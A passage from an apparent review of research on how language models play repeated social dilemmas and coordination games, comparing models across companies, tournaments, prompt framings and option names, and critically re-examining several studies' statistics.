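| Player 2, against always-football | 0% | 100% |
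| Against a copy with the same prompt | 60% | 100% |

In the second row, the remedy made coordination worse. This may be because the player alternated out of step with its partner, which produces fewer matches than never switching.

The other improvements came mostly from yielding to the other player. Against an opponent that always chose ballet, asking GPT-4 to predict the opponent's move first raised its score from 42 points to 63, but raised the opponent's from 60 to 90. When two copies of GPT-4 with the new prompt played each other, they coordinated without taking turns. Both chose player 1's favourite in every round, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70.

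An agent that predicts its opponent's move and then chooses the best reply earns 70 points against a stubborn opponent, whereas it would earn none if it were stubborn too. But an agent that always does this will give way to any opponent that reliably refuses to, and over many matches that opponent will get more of the points.

### The experiment with 195 people

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people through Prolific to play ten rounds of each game. They told participants that each opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but every opponent was GPT-4. One group played both games against GPT-4 with the plain prompt, and the other played both against the version that predicted first. The researchers varied the order of the games and paid a bonus of one cent per point, up to £2. After each game, participants guessed whether they had played a person.

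The Bayes factor in the table is the probability of the data if the two prompts have different effects, divided by their probability if they don't. Values well above 1 are evidence of a difference, and values well below 1 are evidence against one.

| Outcome | Effect of asking for a prediction first | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' score, Battle of the Sexes | Higher | 80.6 |
| Rounds matched, Battle of the Sexes | More | 13.4 |
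| Participants' score, prisoner's dilemma | No clear difference | 0.2 |
| Joint cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Slightly more | 6.5 |
| Participants who took GPT-4 for a person | More | 17.6 |

The new prompt helped people in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation without raising participants' scores. The last row makes both results harder to interpret, because people tend to cooperate less with partners they take for machines. Some of the extra cooperation may have occurred because GPT-4's play looked more human rather than because it made better choices.

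These are the participants' scores, but whoever the agent acts for would also want to know the agent's. Every match gives the two sides 17 points in total, so more matches mean more points for both. The split depends on who yields, and the matches between models suggest that the predicting version of GPT-4 yields often. A company whose agent schedules deliveries with customers might accept that in exchange for fewer failed appointments, but a buyer whose agent bargains over the same few terms every month might not.

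### Conventions in larger groups

Two players can agree on a schedule only if each can tell what the other expects. In a larger group, players can rely on a convention for this. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024 preprint, published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how such conventions arise among language models. In their naming game, agents from a population meet in pairs, each picks a name from a common list, and both gain if the names match. No agent sees what the whole population is doing.

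Populations of agents running Meta's Llama 3 70B settled on a shared name under a range of settings, and the winning name was often predictable. When agents could choose only between Q and M, the population settled on M in all 40 runs, and with X and Y it settled on X in all 40. With F and J, the letters that Akata and colleagues used, F won 24 of 40 runs, a split that chance could explain. With all 26 letters available, agents favoured A before they had any history, and their populations settled on it.

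The naming game is easier than the Battle of the Sexes because no agent loses by accepting another's choice. A bias that all agents share helps them settle on the same name. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two players prefer different outcomes. The conventions that formed in these populations are therefore evidence that models can coordinate when their interests agree, but they don't show whether models will share the gains fairly when their interests conflict.

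### Newer models

At least one model released in 2026 still has the weakness that Akata and colleagues found in 2023. The evidence on the strongest current models is not detailed enough to show whether they share it.

The clearest test is in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), where two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B played at least 200 rounds together. In one of its games, two firms each choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. The cooperative arrangement is for the firms to take turns running promotions, with a two-round price war as the penalty for breaking the pattern. The researchers described this arrangement in the prompt and told each copy to expect the other to follow it. They then compared three ways of choosing a move:

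- The model answers directly, with its usual reasoning switched off.
- The model predicts the partner's next move and then chooses, as in Akata and colleagues' remedy.
- A planning program asks the model which strategy on a short list the partner seems to follow, simulates several replies to that strategy, and plays the one that earns most over time.

In rounds 190 to 200 of 20 matches, the pairs with the planning program followed the turn-taking pattern 100% of the time, while the pairs that answered directly or predicted first never did. When the researchers hid the payoffs and the players had to learn them from noisy results, the rates were 75.9% for the pairs with the planning program, 3.6% for those that predicted first and 0% for those that answered directly.

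Both simpler methods had scored 100% in an earlier experiment that counted any stable outcome as a success, even both firms promoting in every round. Predicting one move ahead helps a player avoid a bad reply in the current round, but it doesn't show when accepting less now would lead to a better result in the next round. The planning program can find such cases because it compares whole sequences of moves. Its success depended on a list of strategies that the researchers provided, and a stranger's strategy might not be on an agent's list.

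The same three methods scored 0%, 0% and 100% in the Battle of the Sexes when the researchers prescribed a cooperative path. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers describe two such paths, one that alternates between the options and one that stays on a single option. A pair stuck on one option would match an alternating path about half the time, so a score of 0% is more consistent with a pair that settled on one option when the other was prescribed.

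*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tests more capable models on Akata and colleagues' game, with the same payoffs and an alternating opponent. Its 25 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched their partners in 62% to 85% of rounds. These rates combine six coordination games, so a model could reach this range while still failing to alternate. One of the six is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so good play there brings the rate down towards 50%. The similarity of the models' rates isn't evidence of skill either, because models that share a weakness would also score alike.

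Agents that often switch between cooperating and defecting can seem to be taking turns when they are not. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports ten-round matches between copies of four small open-weight models. In one of the games, Snowdrift, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 1. Two players who take turns defecting therefore average 3 points each per round, the same as two who always cooperate.

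In nearly all Snowdrift matches between copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, both players switched options every round. But in 88% of those matches they switched together, cooperating in one round and defecting in the next. This averages 1.5 points per round, half the average from taking turns. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B showed the same pattern in 80% of the matches where both players switched every round. Counting only how often each player changed its move would make these matches look like ideal turn-taking.

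Lorè and colleagues then let each player send a non-binding, one-sentence message before every move. Across their four games, the share of rounds in which a player switched fell from 64% to 19%, and average payoffs rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 points per round, depending on the game. The players mostly settled on steady cooperation rather than taking turns. In Snowdrift, steady cooperation earns just as many points as taking turns, but in the Battle of the Sexes, staying on one option would leave the same player with the smaller share every time.

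## Do models from different companies play in different styles, and which styles survive?

Language models given the same prompt and opponent can still play differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that each company's models have a lasting style, and that this style affects which models multiply when a tournament copies its high scorers. After running tournaments in 2025, they concluded that Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's highly cooperative and Anthropic's the most forgiving.

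### The seven tournaments

Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Five of the classic strategies were tit-for-tat, its generous and suspicious versions, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The other five were:

- Random cooperates half the time.
- Alternator cooperates and defects in turn.
- Prober opens with cooperation, defection and cooperation. If the opponent punishes the test, Prober defects from then on. Otherwise it plays tit-for-tat.
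- Gradual answers each defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice.
- Bayesian estimates whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always-cooperate or always-defect, and makes the best reply to the likeliest of these.

Two tournaments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call basic models. Four used the more advanced GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh had 20 agents: four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random.

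These models were small or old even in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so their styles don't describe today's products. The comparison between companies also mixes generations, because Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

Every agent played every other agent once in each of five phases, and the high-scoring strategies gained copies between phases. The models received identical prompts and wrote a short reason before each of their 31,949 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros set the temperature to 0.7 for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku but left Google's models at their default.

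### How each model responded to a defection

The styles are clearest in the response profiles from the three-company tournament, which had a 10% termination chance. As before, the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

| Player | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
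| GPT-4o mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Bayesian (hand-written program) | 0.996 | 0.036 | 0.480 | 0.035 |

All three models nearly always continued mutual cooperation, but they responded differently to defection. After an opponent exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude was also the most likely to return to cooperation after exploiting an opponent, as tit-for-tat always does, while Gemini seldom did.

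These numbers depend on the opponents as well as the model. In the 24-agent tournament with the same 10% termination chance, GPT-4o mini cooperated after CD 15.5% of the time, a third of its rate in the three-company tournament, where most of the agents were language models that cooperated in over 90% of their moves. The models saw up to 20 earlier moves, so they could treat an opponent's first defection differently from its tenth in a row, but the profile counts both as CD.

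The order of the two advanced models was steadier than their levels. GPT-4o mini forgave more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four tournaments with enough data to compare them:

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini, after CD | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after CD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% termination | 0.155 | 0.034 |
| 25% termination | 0.185 | 0.017 |
| 10% termination with mutation | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Three companies, 10% termination | 0.473 | 0.091 |

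In the "Mutation" tournament, the experimenters added a new Random agent to the population in every phase. Both models forgave more there than in the ordinary tournament, although forgiving Random brings no benefit. Random cooperates half the time whatever its opponent does, so a player facing it averages 1.5 points a round by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

### How play changed with the horizon

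With a 75% chance of ending after each move, a game has only a 25% chance of continuing, below the 50% that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation. The table shows how often each company's model cooperated and where its average score per move ranked among the 12 strategies.

| Tournament | Google: cooperation | Google: score and rank | OpenAI: cooperation | OpenAI: score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
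| Basic, 10% | 63.1% | 2.543 (8th) | 80.9% | 2.669 (7th) |
| Basic, 25% | 47.3% | 2.560 (9th) | 80.2% | 2.565 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10% | 85.2% | 2.793 (7th) | 87.6% | 2.803 (6th) |
| Advanced, 25% | 76.8% | 2.718 (4th) | 87.1% | 2.657 (8th) |
| Advanced, 75% | 2.2% | 2.207 (4th) | 95.7% | 2.171 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10%, mutation | 84.4% | 2.825 (7th) | 87.3% | 2.745 (8th) |

Both Google models cooperated less when the termination chance rose from 10% to 25%, while both OpenAI models barely changed. At 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating. The prompt stated the termination chance and nothing else in the set-up changed, so this is good evidence that the stated chance affected Gemini's play.

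Payne and Alloui-Cros write that GPT-4o mini's cooperation "skyrocketed" when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, but the increase may come from the matches being so short. They average 1.33 rounds, so about three decisions in four are opening moves, made before the opponent has had a chance to defect. When the chance of ending is 10%, only about a tenth of decisions are opening moves. A model that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will therefore show a higher cooperation rate in short matches without changing its strategy. GPT-4o mini's mistake was not switching to defection as its opening move.

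The profiles from this tournament rest on very few decisions. GPT-4o mini made 194 moves before it died out. Its cooperation rate of 0.167 after CD matches one forgiving move and the five retaliations that Payne and Alloui-Cros describe. Gemini made about 1,378 moves and cooperated on roughly 30, all of them opening moves. Only a quarter of matches continue past any given round, so Gemini's cooperation rates of zero after CC and CD are based on about eight decisions combined.

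Other models respond differently to the prospect of playing the same partner again, or don't respond to it at all. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with fixed and shuffled partners. Shuffling gives a player less reason to build a relationship. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Falcon and Gemma did so nearly every time. Llama and Phi cooperated more when the partners changed. The comparison used one payoff structure, and the researchers recommend repeating each condition in independent runs.

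### The reproduction rule

To decide how many copies of a strategy entered the next phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros first calculated its fitness F, meaning its average score per move. They compared this with F̄, the average fitness of all the strategies still present, counting each strategy once however many copies it had. A strategy with N copies then received a provisional number of

N × (F / F̄)²

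copies. Squaring the ratio makes differences in score count for more. The program then rounded each result to a whole number, so a strategy with fewer than half a copy died out. If the total exceeded the original population, the program removed copies of the lowest-scoring strategy. If the total fell short, it added copies of the highest-scoring one.

Rounding matters a great deal when every strategy starts with two copies. To gain a third, a strategy needs 2(F / F̄)² to reach 2.5, so F must be at least √1.25 times the average, which is 11.8% above it. To lose one, it must score more than 13.4% below the average. Larger groups are more sensitive:

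| Copies now | Score needed to gain one by rounding | Score at which it loses one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% above average | 29.3% below |
| 2 | 11.8% above | 13.4% below |
| 4 | 6.1% above | 6.5% below |
| 8 | 3.1% above | 3.2% below |
| 16 | 1.6% above | 1.6% below |

A strategy that gets an early lead can therefore grow on margins that would have gained it nothing at the start.

### Who grew and who died out

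The next table gives the populations in the fifth phase. Each strategy began with two copies, or four in the three-company tournament.

| Tournament | Google's model | OpenAI's model | Other strategies that grew | Died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift 6, grim trigger 5, Bayesian 3 | Alternator, Prober, Random, suspicious tit-for-tat |
| Basic, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat 3 | None |
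| Advanced, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian 7 | Alternator, Random |
| Advanced, 25% | 2 | 2 | None | None |
| Advanced, 75% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious tit-for-tat 8 | All the others |
| Advanced, 10%, mutation | 3 | 2 | Bayesian 4, generous tit-for-tat 4, Gradual 3, win-stay lose-shift 3 | Alternator, Prober, suspicious tit-for-tat |
| Three companies, 10% | 6 | 3 | Bayesian 6, Claude 3 Haiku 5 | Random |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the language models highly competitive because they almost always survived. But survival is weak evidence of that, since a strategy with two copies can score 13% below the average and keep both. By average score, the models finished between fourth and ninth out of twelve, and in the 24-agent tournaments at 10% the strategies that grew most were always hand-written programs. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a larger test, with a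 field of 240, in which language models did as well as the best-known classic strategies and sometimes better. The researchers had tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent play.

No strategy gained or lost a copy in the advanced tournament with a 25% termination chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this chance an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot", high enough to punish naive play but low enough for cooperation to last. Rounding is a simpler explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.718 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.657, a ratio of 1.023. If those scores had held through all four rounds of reproduction, reproduction without rounding would have given Gemini about 20% more copies than GPT-4o mini (1.023⁸ ≈ 1.20). Because each had two copies, rounding removed the difference in every round.

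Several of the other changes are gains of one copy in one phase. GPT-4o mini's success at 10% was a rise from two copies to three, as was Gemini's in the tournament with mutation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, with random match lengths and a random player, so another run might not repeat changes this small. Their commentary also doesn't match their population counts in places. They report four copies of Gemini at the end of the mutation tournament, but the count is three, and they describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as declining at 25%, but its count stays at two.

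Match length also affected some of their comparisons. Against win-stay lose-shift, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.65 points a match and Gemini 1.5 Flash 29.34, which they take as a sign that the newer model played much better. But no strategy earns much more than 3 points a round against win-stay lose-shift over time, so the newer model's 20 matches must have averaged about twelve rounds or more. The expected average was 9.6, so part of the newer model's advantage came from longer matches. Reproduction was based on score per move, which largely avoids this problem.

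Gemini's takeover at 75% is too large to dismiss as chance. Most of the classic strategies open with cooperation, so a player that opens with defection usually collects 5 points, and three matches in four end after that first round. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which always defects first, grew as fast as Gemini at first, both going from two copies to four. Before the fourth phase, the five remaining strategies died out and Gemini took all nine of their places. The rule for filling empty places may have enlarged that jump, since it gives every spare place to the highest scorer, however small its lead.

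In the 75% condition, an agent could succeed by defecting first, without modeling its opponent. The case for calling Gemini 2.5 Flash adaptable therefore depends on its play across all the conditions. In the 10% condition, suspicious tit-for-tat declined in every 24-agent tournament, while Gemini switched to cooperating and kept at least its original two copies.

The results of the three-company tournament are harder to explain by style alone. Claude 3 Haiku forgave more than GPT-4o mini, yet it ended with five copies and GPT-4o mini with three. GPT-4o mini had five copies until the third phase, then lost two in a single step.

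### Do the written reasons drive the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model arrives at its move by writing the reason, rather than adding the reason afterwards to justify a choice already made. They had two language models, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, each label a random tenth of the reasons. The labels recorded whether a reason mentioned how long the match might last and whether it modelled the opponent.

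The two coders agreed on 84% of the first kind of label and 87% of the second, but they used different definitions of "modelling the opponent". Gemini required an explicit guess about the opponent's type, while Claude accepted any reaction to the opponent's moves. Each coder also labelled reasons from its own model family. The published figures for the share of Gemini's reasons that mention the horizon conflict, with one table giving about 95% and the counts in another adding up to 70%.

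Unlike in *Nicer Than Humans*, the prompt asked for the reason before the move, so the reason could influence the choice. This order supports their argument, and their best evidence comes from cases where a model's reasoning contained a mistake and its move fit the mistake better than the facts. In the 75% tournament, Gemini once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33, and it cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. An OpenAI model once wrote that both players had always cooperated, although the opponent had just defected, and then cooperated itself.

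However, these are two cases out of nearly 32,000, and the statistical evidence is weaker. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of the sampled cases where they modelled the opponent and in none of the cases where they didn't, though there were only about 23 of the latter. A model that is about to retaliate is also likely to mention the defection, so the link could arise even if the text didn't affect the move.

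The link between mentioning the horizon and cooperating was also inconsistent. With a 25% chance of ending, Google's models cooperated 62.5% of the time when they mentioned the horizon and 81.6% when they didn't. In the mutation tournament, they cooperated 93.4% of the time when they mentioned it and 13.6% when they didn't. GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned the horizon but drew the wrong conclusion from it, citing the 75% chance of ending as a reason to build trust.

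Payne and Alloui-Cros's results make it plausible that the written reasoning affects some moves, but they don't show how often. A direct test, which they did not run, would change only the written reason, for instance by inserting a false estimate of the remaining rounds, and check whether the move changed.

### Do the styles last from one version to the next?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, an independent study by Felipe Affonso, also includes GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its figures pool ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and most matches had a known length of ten rounds. Despite these different conditions, GPT-4o mini again cooperated more, in 50.3% of its moves compared with 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After an opponent's defection, the rates were 18.3% and 11.1%.

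Their successors ranked in the opposite order, with Gemini 3 Flash cooperating in 56.8% of its moves and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%. The table lists each company's small and large models from older to newer.

| Company | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
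| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Only the small models fit Affonso's report that OpenAI's models became less cooperative over time and Google's more so. Among the large models, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell and then recovered, and Google's dropped by 20 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Knowing which of these two companies made a model also does little to predict how it will play, although Affonso calls the company the best predictor of cooperation. OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%, while the two companies' averages are only about six points apart.

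Anthropic's models look more consistent, with four large models between 69.0% and 71.5%. When Affonso compared the vocabulary of the models' explanations, Anthropic's models also resembled each other, while OpenAI's resembled other companies' models more than each other. Claude's style may have changed since Claude 3 Haiku. In the three-company tournament, that model cooperated after at least 40% of its opponents' defections, whether it had cooperated or defected itself. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after 5.1% of them. The opponents differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

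Differences between opponents also complicate comparisons within Affonso's data. The large models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google played only against fixed strategies, while the small models also played each other. Opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 moved and 50% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. After the opening round, Opus cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. If Opus had kept its own response rates but faced the mix of opponents' moves that Haiku faced, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time. Opponents' behavior could therefore explain more than half of the gap, although a model's own play also influences how its opponents behave.

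Behaviour in the last round varied within companies too. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of its tenth rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 32.2%. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten, much like Gemini 3 Pro's.

### When models write a whole strategy in advance

In another group of studies, models write a complete strategy before play begins instead of choosing each move during the game. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced this design, which lets a user inspect the strategy before using it. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated it with four newer models and interpreted the results as support for Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of Google's models as aggressive and OpenAI's as cooperative.

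Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model from the same company turned into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the classic payoffs. He then used a Moran process to simulate populations of twelve agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy of that kind for every match. The process repeatedly replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of another, with high scorers more likely to be copied, until one attitude had taken over.

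The table shows how often aggression took over when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. If scores had made no difference, aggression would have taken over in 67% of runs. The last two rows come from the 2025 study.

| Model | Direct prompt | Real-world story | Model revises its own strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
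| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |

Aggression did better among the Google models' strategies than among GPT-5.4 Mini's under every prompt, which fits the earlier findings. But the prompt mattered as much as the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate with the direct prompt and one of the highest after revising its strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar's evidence for a gap between companies includes a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% with the story prompt to Claude's 12% with the direct prompt. When both models get the story prompt, the gap is much smaller but still large, at 65% to 32%.

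He also describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as virtually indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is true for direct prompts and equal starting numbers, where aggression took over in 2% and 4% of runs. When aggressive agents started in the majority, the figures were 12% and 36%, and for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-4o they were 22% and 66%. The evidence for a stable style therefore depends on the starting population.

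The researcher asked for aggressive strategies, so these results also depend partly on how well each model writes them, which is different from its willingness to cooperate. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in at most 2.5% of rounds against any group. Opponents retaliated, and these strategies earned between 1.02 and 1.08 points a round, less than half of what the model's cooperative strategies earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 41% of rounds even with each other and earned 2 points or more. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies may have failed because they were crude, and their scores don't show how the model would play if it chose its own goal.

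A company's model might also write a good strategy that its coding model then translates badly. *Not a Monolith* (2026) addresses this by separating writing strategies from coding them. It applies this method to models from Chinese laboratories and finds differences between the laboratories too, so even models from the same country do not share one style.

### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked for the same styles in simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to nuclear war. Three of the 21 games matched a model against a copy of itself. The games are only loosely comparable with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they have no fixed payoff table and a model wins by defeating its rival or finishing ahead of it.

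The results fit the styles of 2025 poorly, although Payne reports "striking parallels" with them. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline and two of six when there was one. GPT-4o mini failed to adjust to a short horizon in 2025, but its successor, GPT-5.2, won six of eight games with a deadline and lost all four without one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the horizon was short, but Gemini 3 Flash lost eight of its twelve games overall.

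In *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), Semafor reports the labels "calculating hawk" for Claude, "Jekyll and Hyde" for GPT-5.2 and "madman" for Gemini. Semafor cautions that the scenarios were extreme and that the models were not the companies' best. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any game, so there is little to compare with the readiness to forgive that had set Claude 3 Haiku apart.

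## How much does the wording of the game change their play?

Studies that compare different companies' models usually use the same prompt for every model, so they don't show whether the differences would hold under another prompt. Researchers call the effects of wording "framing". The term covers the story around the game, the names of the options, the goal or personality that the prompt assigns, the language it is written in, and the size of the payoffs.

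A player that cared only about its payoffs would ignore the names, the language and the units. But a persona, such as an instruction to be selfish, is supposed to change play. A story may change only the setting, or it may also give the player a new goal.

### Cover stories

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined five stories with four games and gave each combination 300 times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The games assign the same four payoffs in different ways.

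| Game | T | R | P | S | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | The opposite of the other player's move |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | The same as the other player's move |
| Prisoner's delight | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Cooperate |

The stories were a summit between two countries, a meeting of two chief executives, talks on environmental rules, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends making a decision. Every game lasted one round, and the prompts stated that the meeting would happen only once. The results therefore show how a story affects a single choice, but not how it affects retaliation or forgiveness.

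GPT-4 cooperated with a friend in all four games. In the other stories, it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight, where mutual cooperation has the highest payoff, and defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift, where defecting against a cooperator does. It played snowdrift much like the prisoner's dilemma, although mutual defection in snowdrift gives both players the game's worst payoff. Llama 2 distinguished the four games better, but the story affected it more. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting always earns a player fewer points than cooperating.

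Neither the story nor the game had much effect on GPT-3.5's choices in Lorè and Heydari's study, although they describe the model as highly sensitive to context. The story had more effect than the game. In their statistical analysis, the importance scores for all the games and stories add up to about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.88 for GPT-4, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of the model's choices.

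The friends story also changed the goal. The chief executives' instructions were to seek the largest profit, while the friends' were to choose what was best for their friendship and their personal values. When GPT-4 cooperated with a friend, it may simply have been following that instruction. A cleaner test of the story's effect would have kept the same goal in every story.

The emotional tone of a prompt can also affect how models play. *Framing the Game* (2025) describes experiments by Mozikov and colleagues in which emotional prompts changed GPT-3.5's choices in ways that resembled human reactions. GPT-4 played more rationally, except when the prompt expressed anger.

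### The names of the options

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. Two copies of the same open-weight model played each other with the classic payoffs, and each replied with only its move. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium. The table gives the first copy's average cooperation rate at temperature 0.7. Each of the last two rows adds a change to the prompt in the row above.

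| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task, game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs doubled, plus one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" as the options | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Replacing those two words cut their cooperation by roughly half or more, although the payoffs stayed the same.

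The neutral names made play erratic. In single runs at temperature 0, the first copy of Qwen2.5 72B still chose the cooperative shape in every round, while the first copy of Qwen2.5 32B chose it in only 8% of rounds. Each average comes from three to five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also checked which move Llama 3 8B would have favoured if processing had stopped after each of its 32 layers. With the original option names, the probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer cut it to 39%. When the options were called "Circle" and "Square" instead, the late rise disappeared, which supports the view that the original names trigger it.

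They also argue that the size of the last layer's correction matches how three models play when they reason before moving, but their own results contradict this. Llama 3 70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, at 82%, yet it defected in almost every round when it reasoned first.

### Does the model recognise the game?

A model may answer the prisoner's dilemma by repeating its training data instead of working out the solution. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to tests that use famous games, whose solutions appear thousands of times in the training data. A correct answer on such a test therefore doesn't show whether the model could solve an unfamiliar game.

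The textbook answer is ambiguous, because defection is the equilibrium of a single round, while accounts of Axelrod's tournaments praise cooperation and tit-for-tat. Llama 3 8B defected steadily only when the prompt named the game, which is consistent with recalling the first answer. The larger models cooperated even when told that mutual defection was the equilibrium, so they were not reciting that solution.

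A model can also mistake one game for another. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain a choice in the stag hunt, it called the game a classic prisoner's dilemma and said that defecting was the safe option. It then cooperated because both players would gain, which was a reasonable move in the stag hunt.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and called the options "Circle" and "Square", to remove familiar payoffs as well as familiar names. In the six games that were social dilemmas, the three models that had always cooperated in the named prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds, and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in at most 1%.

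These rates seem to describe only one of the two copies. In one game, the published rate for Llama 3 8B is zero, but the distance from equilibrium implies that the other copy cooperated in about 69% of rounds. The six dilemmas also differ in how much a player gains by defecting, so part of the drop in cooperation could be a response to the payoffs.

The models showed little skill in the disguised games. Qwen2.5 72B chose moves at close to the frequencies of an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none. Twelve of the games had no stable pair of fixed moves. In five of those, two copies of Llama 3 8B at temperature 0 repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on, and one copy lost every one of those rounds, by up to 391 points in total.

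Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models reason about the game. They cite the models' written rationales, the fact that matches between language models produce situations no earlier tournament contained, and the different playing styles of models trained on similar material. The last two points don't rule out recall, because a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat gives a move for any history, and two models could recall different rules. Disguising the game tests more directly whether models reason or recall, but the evidence from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos covers only four models, all older than the current generation.

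### Personas

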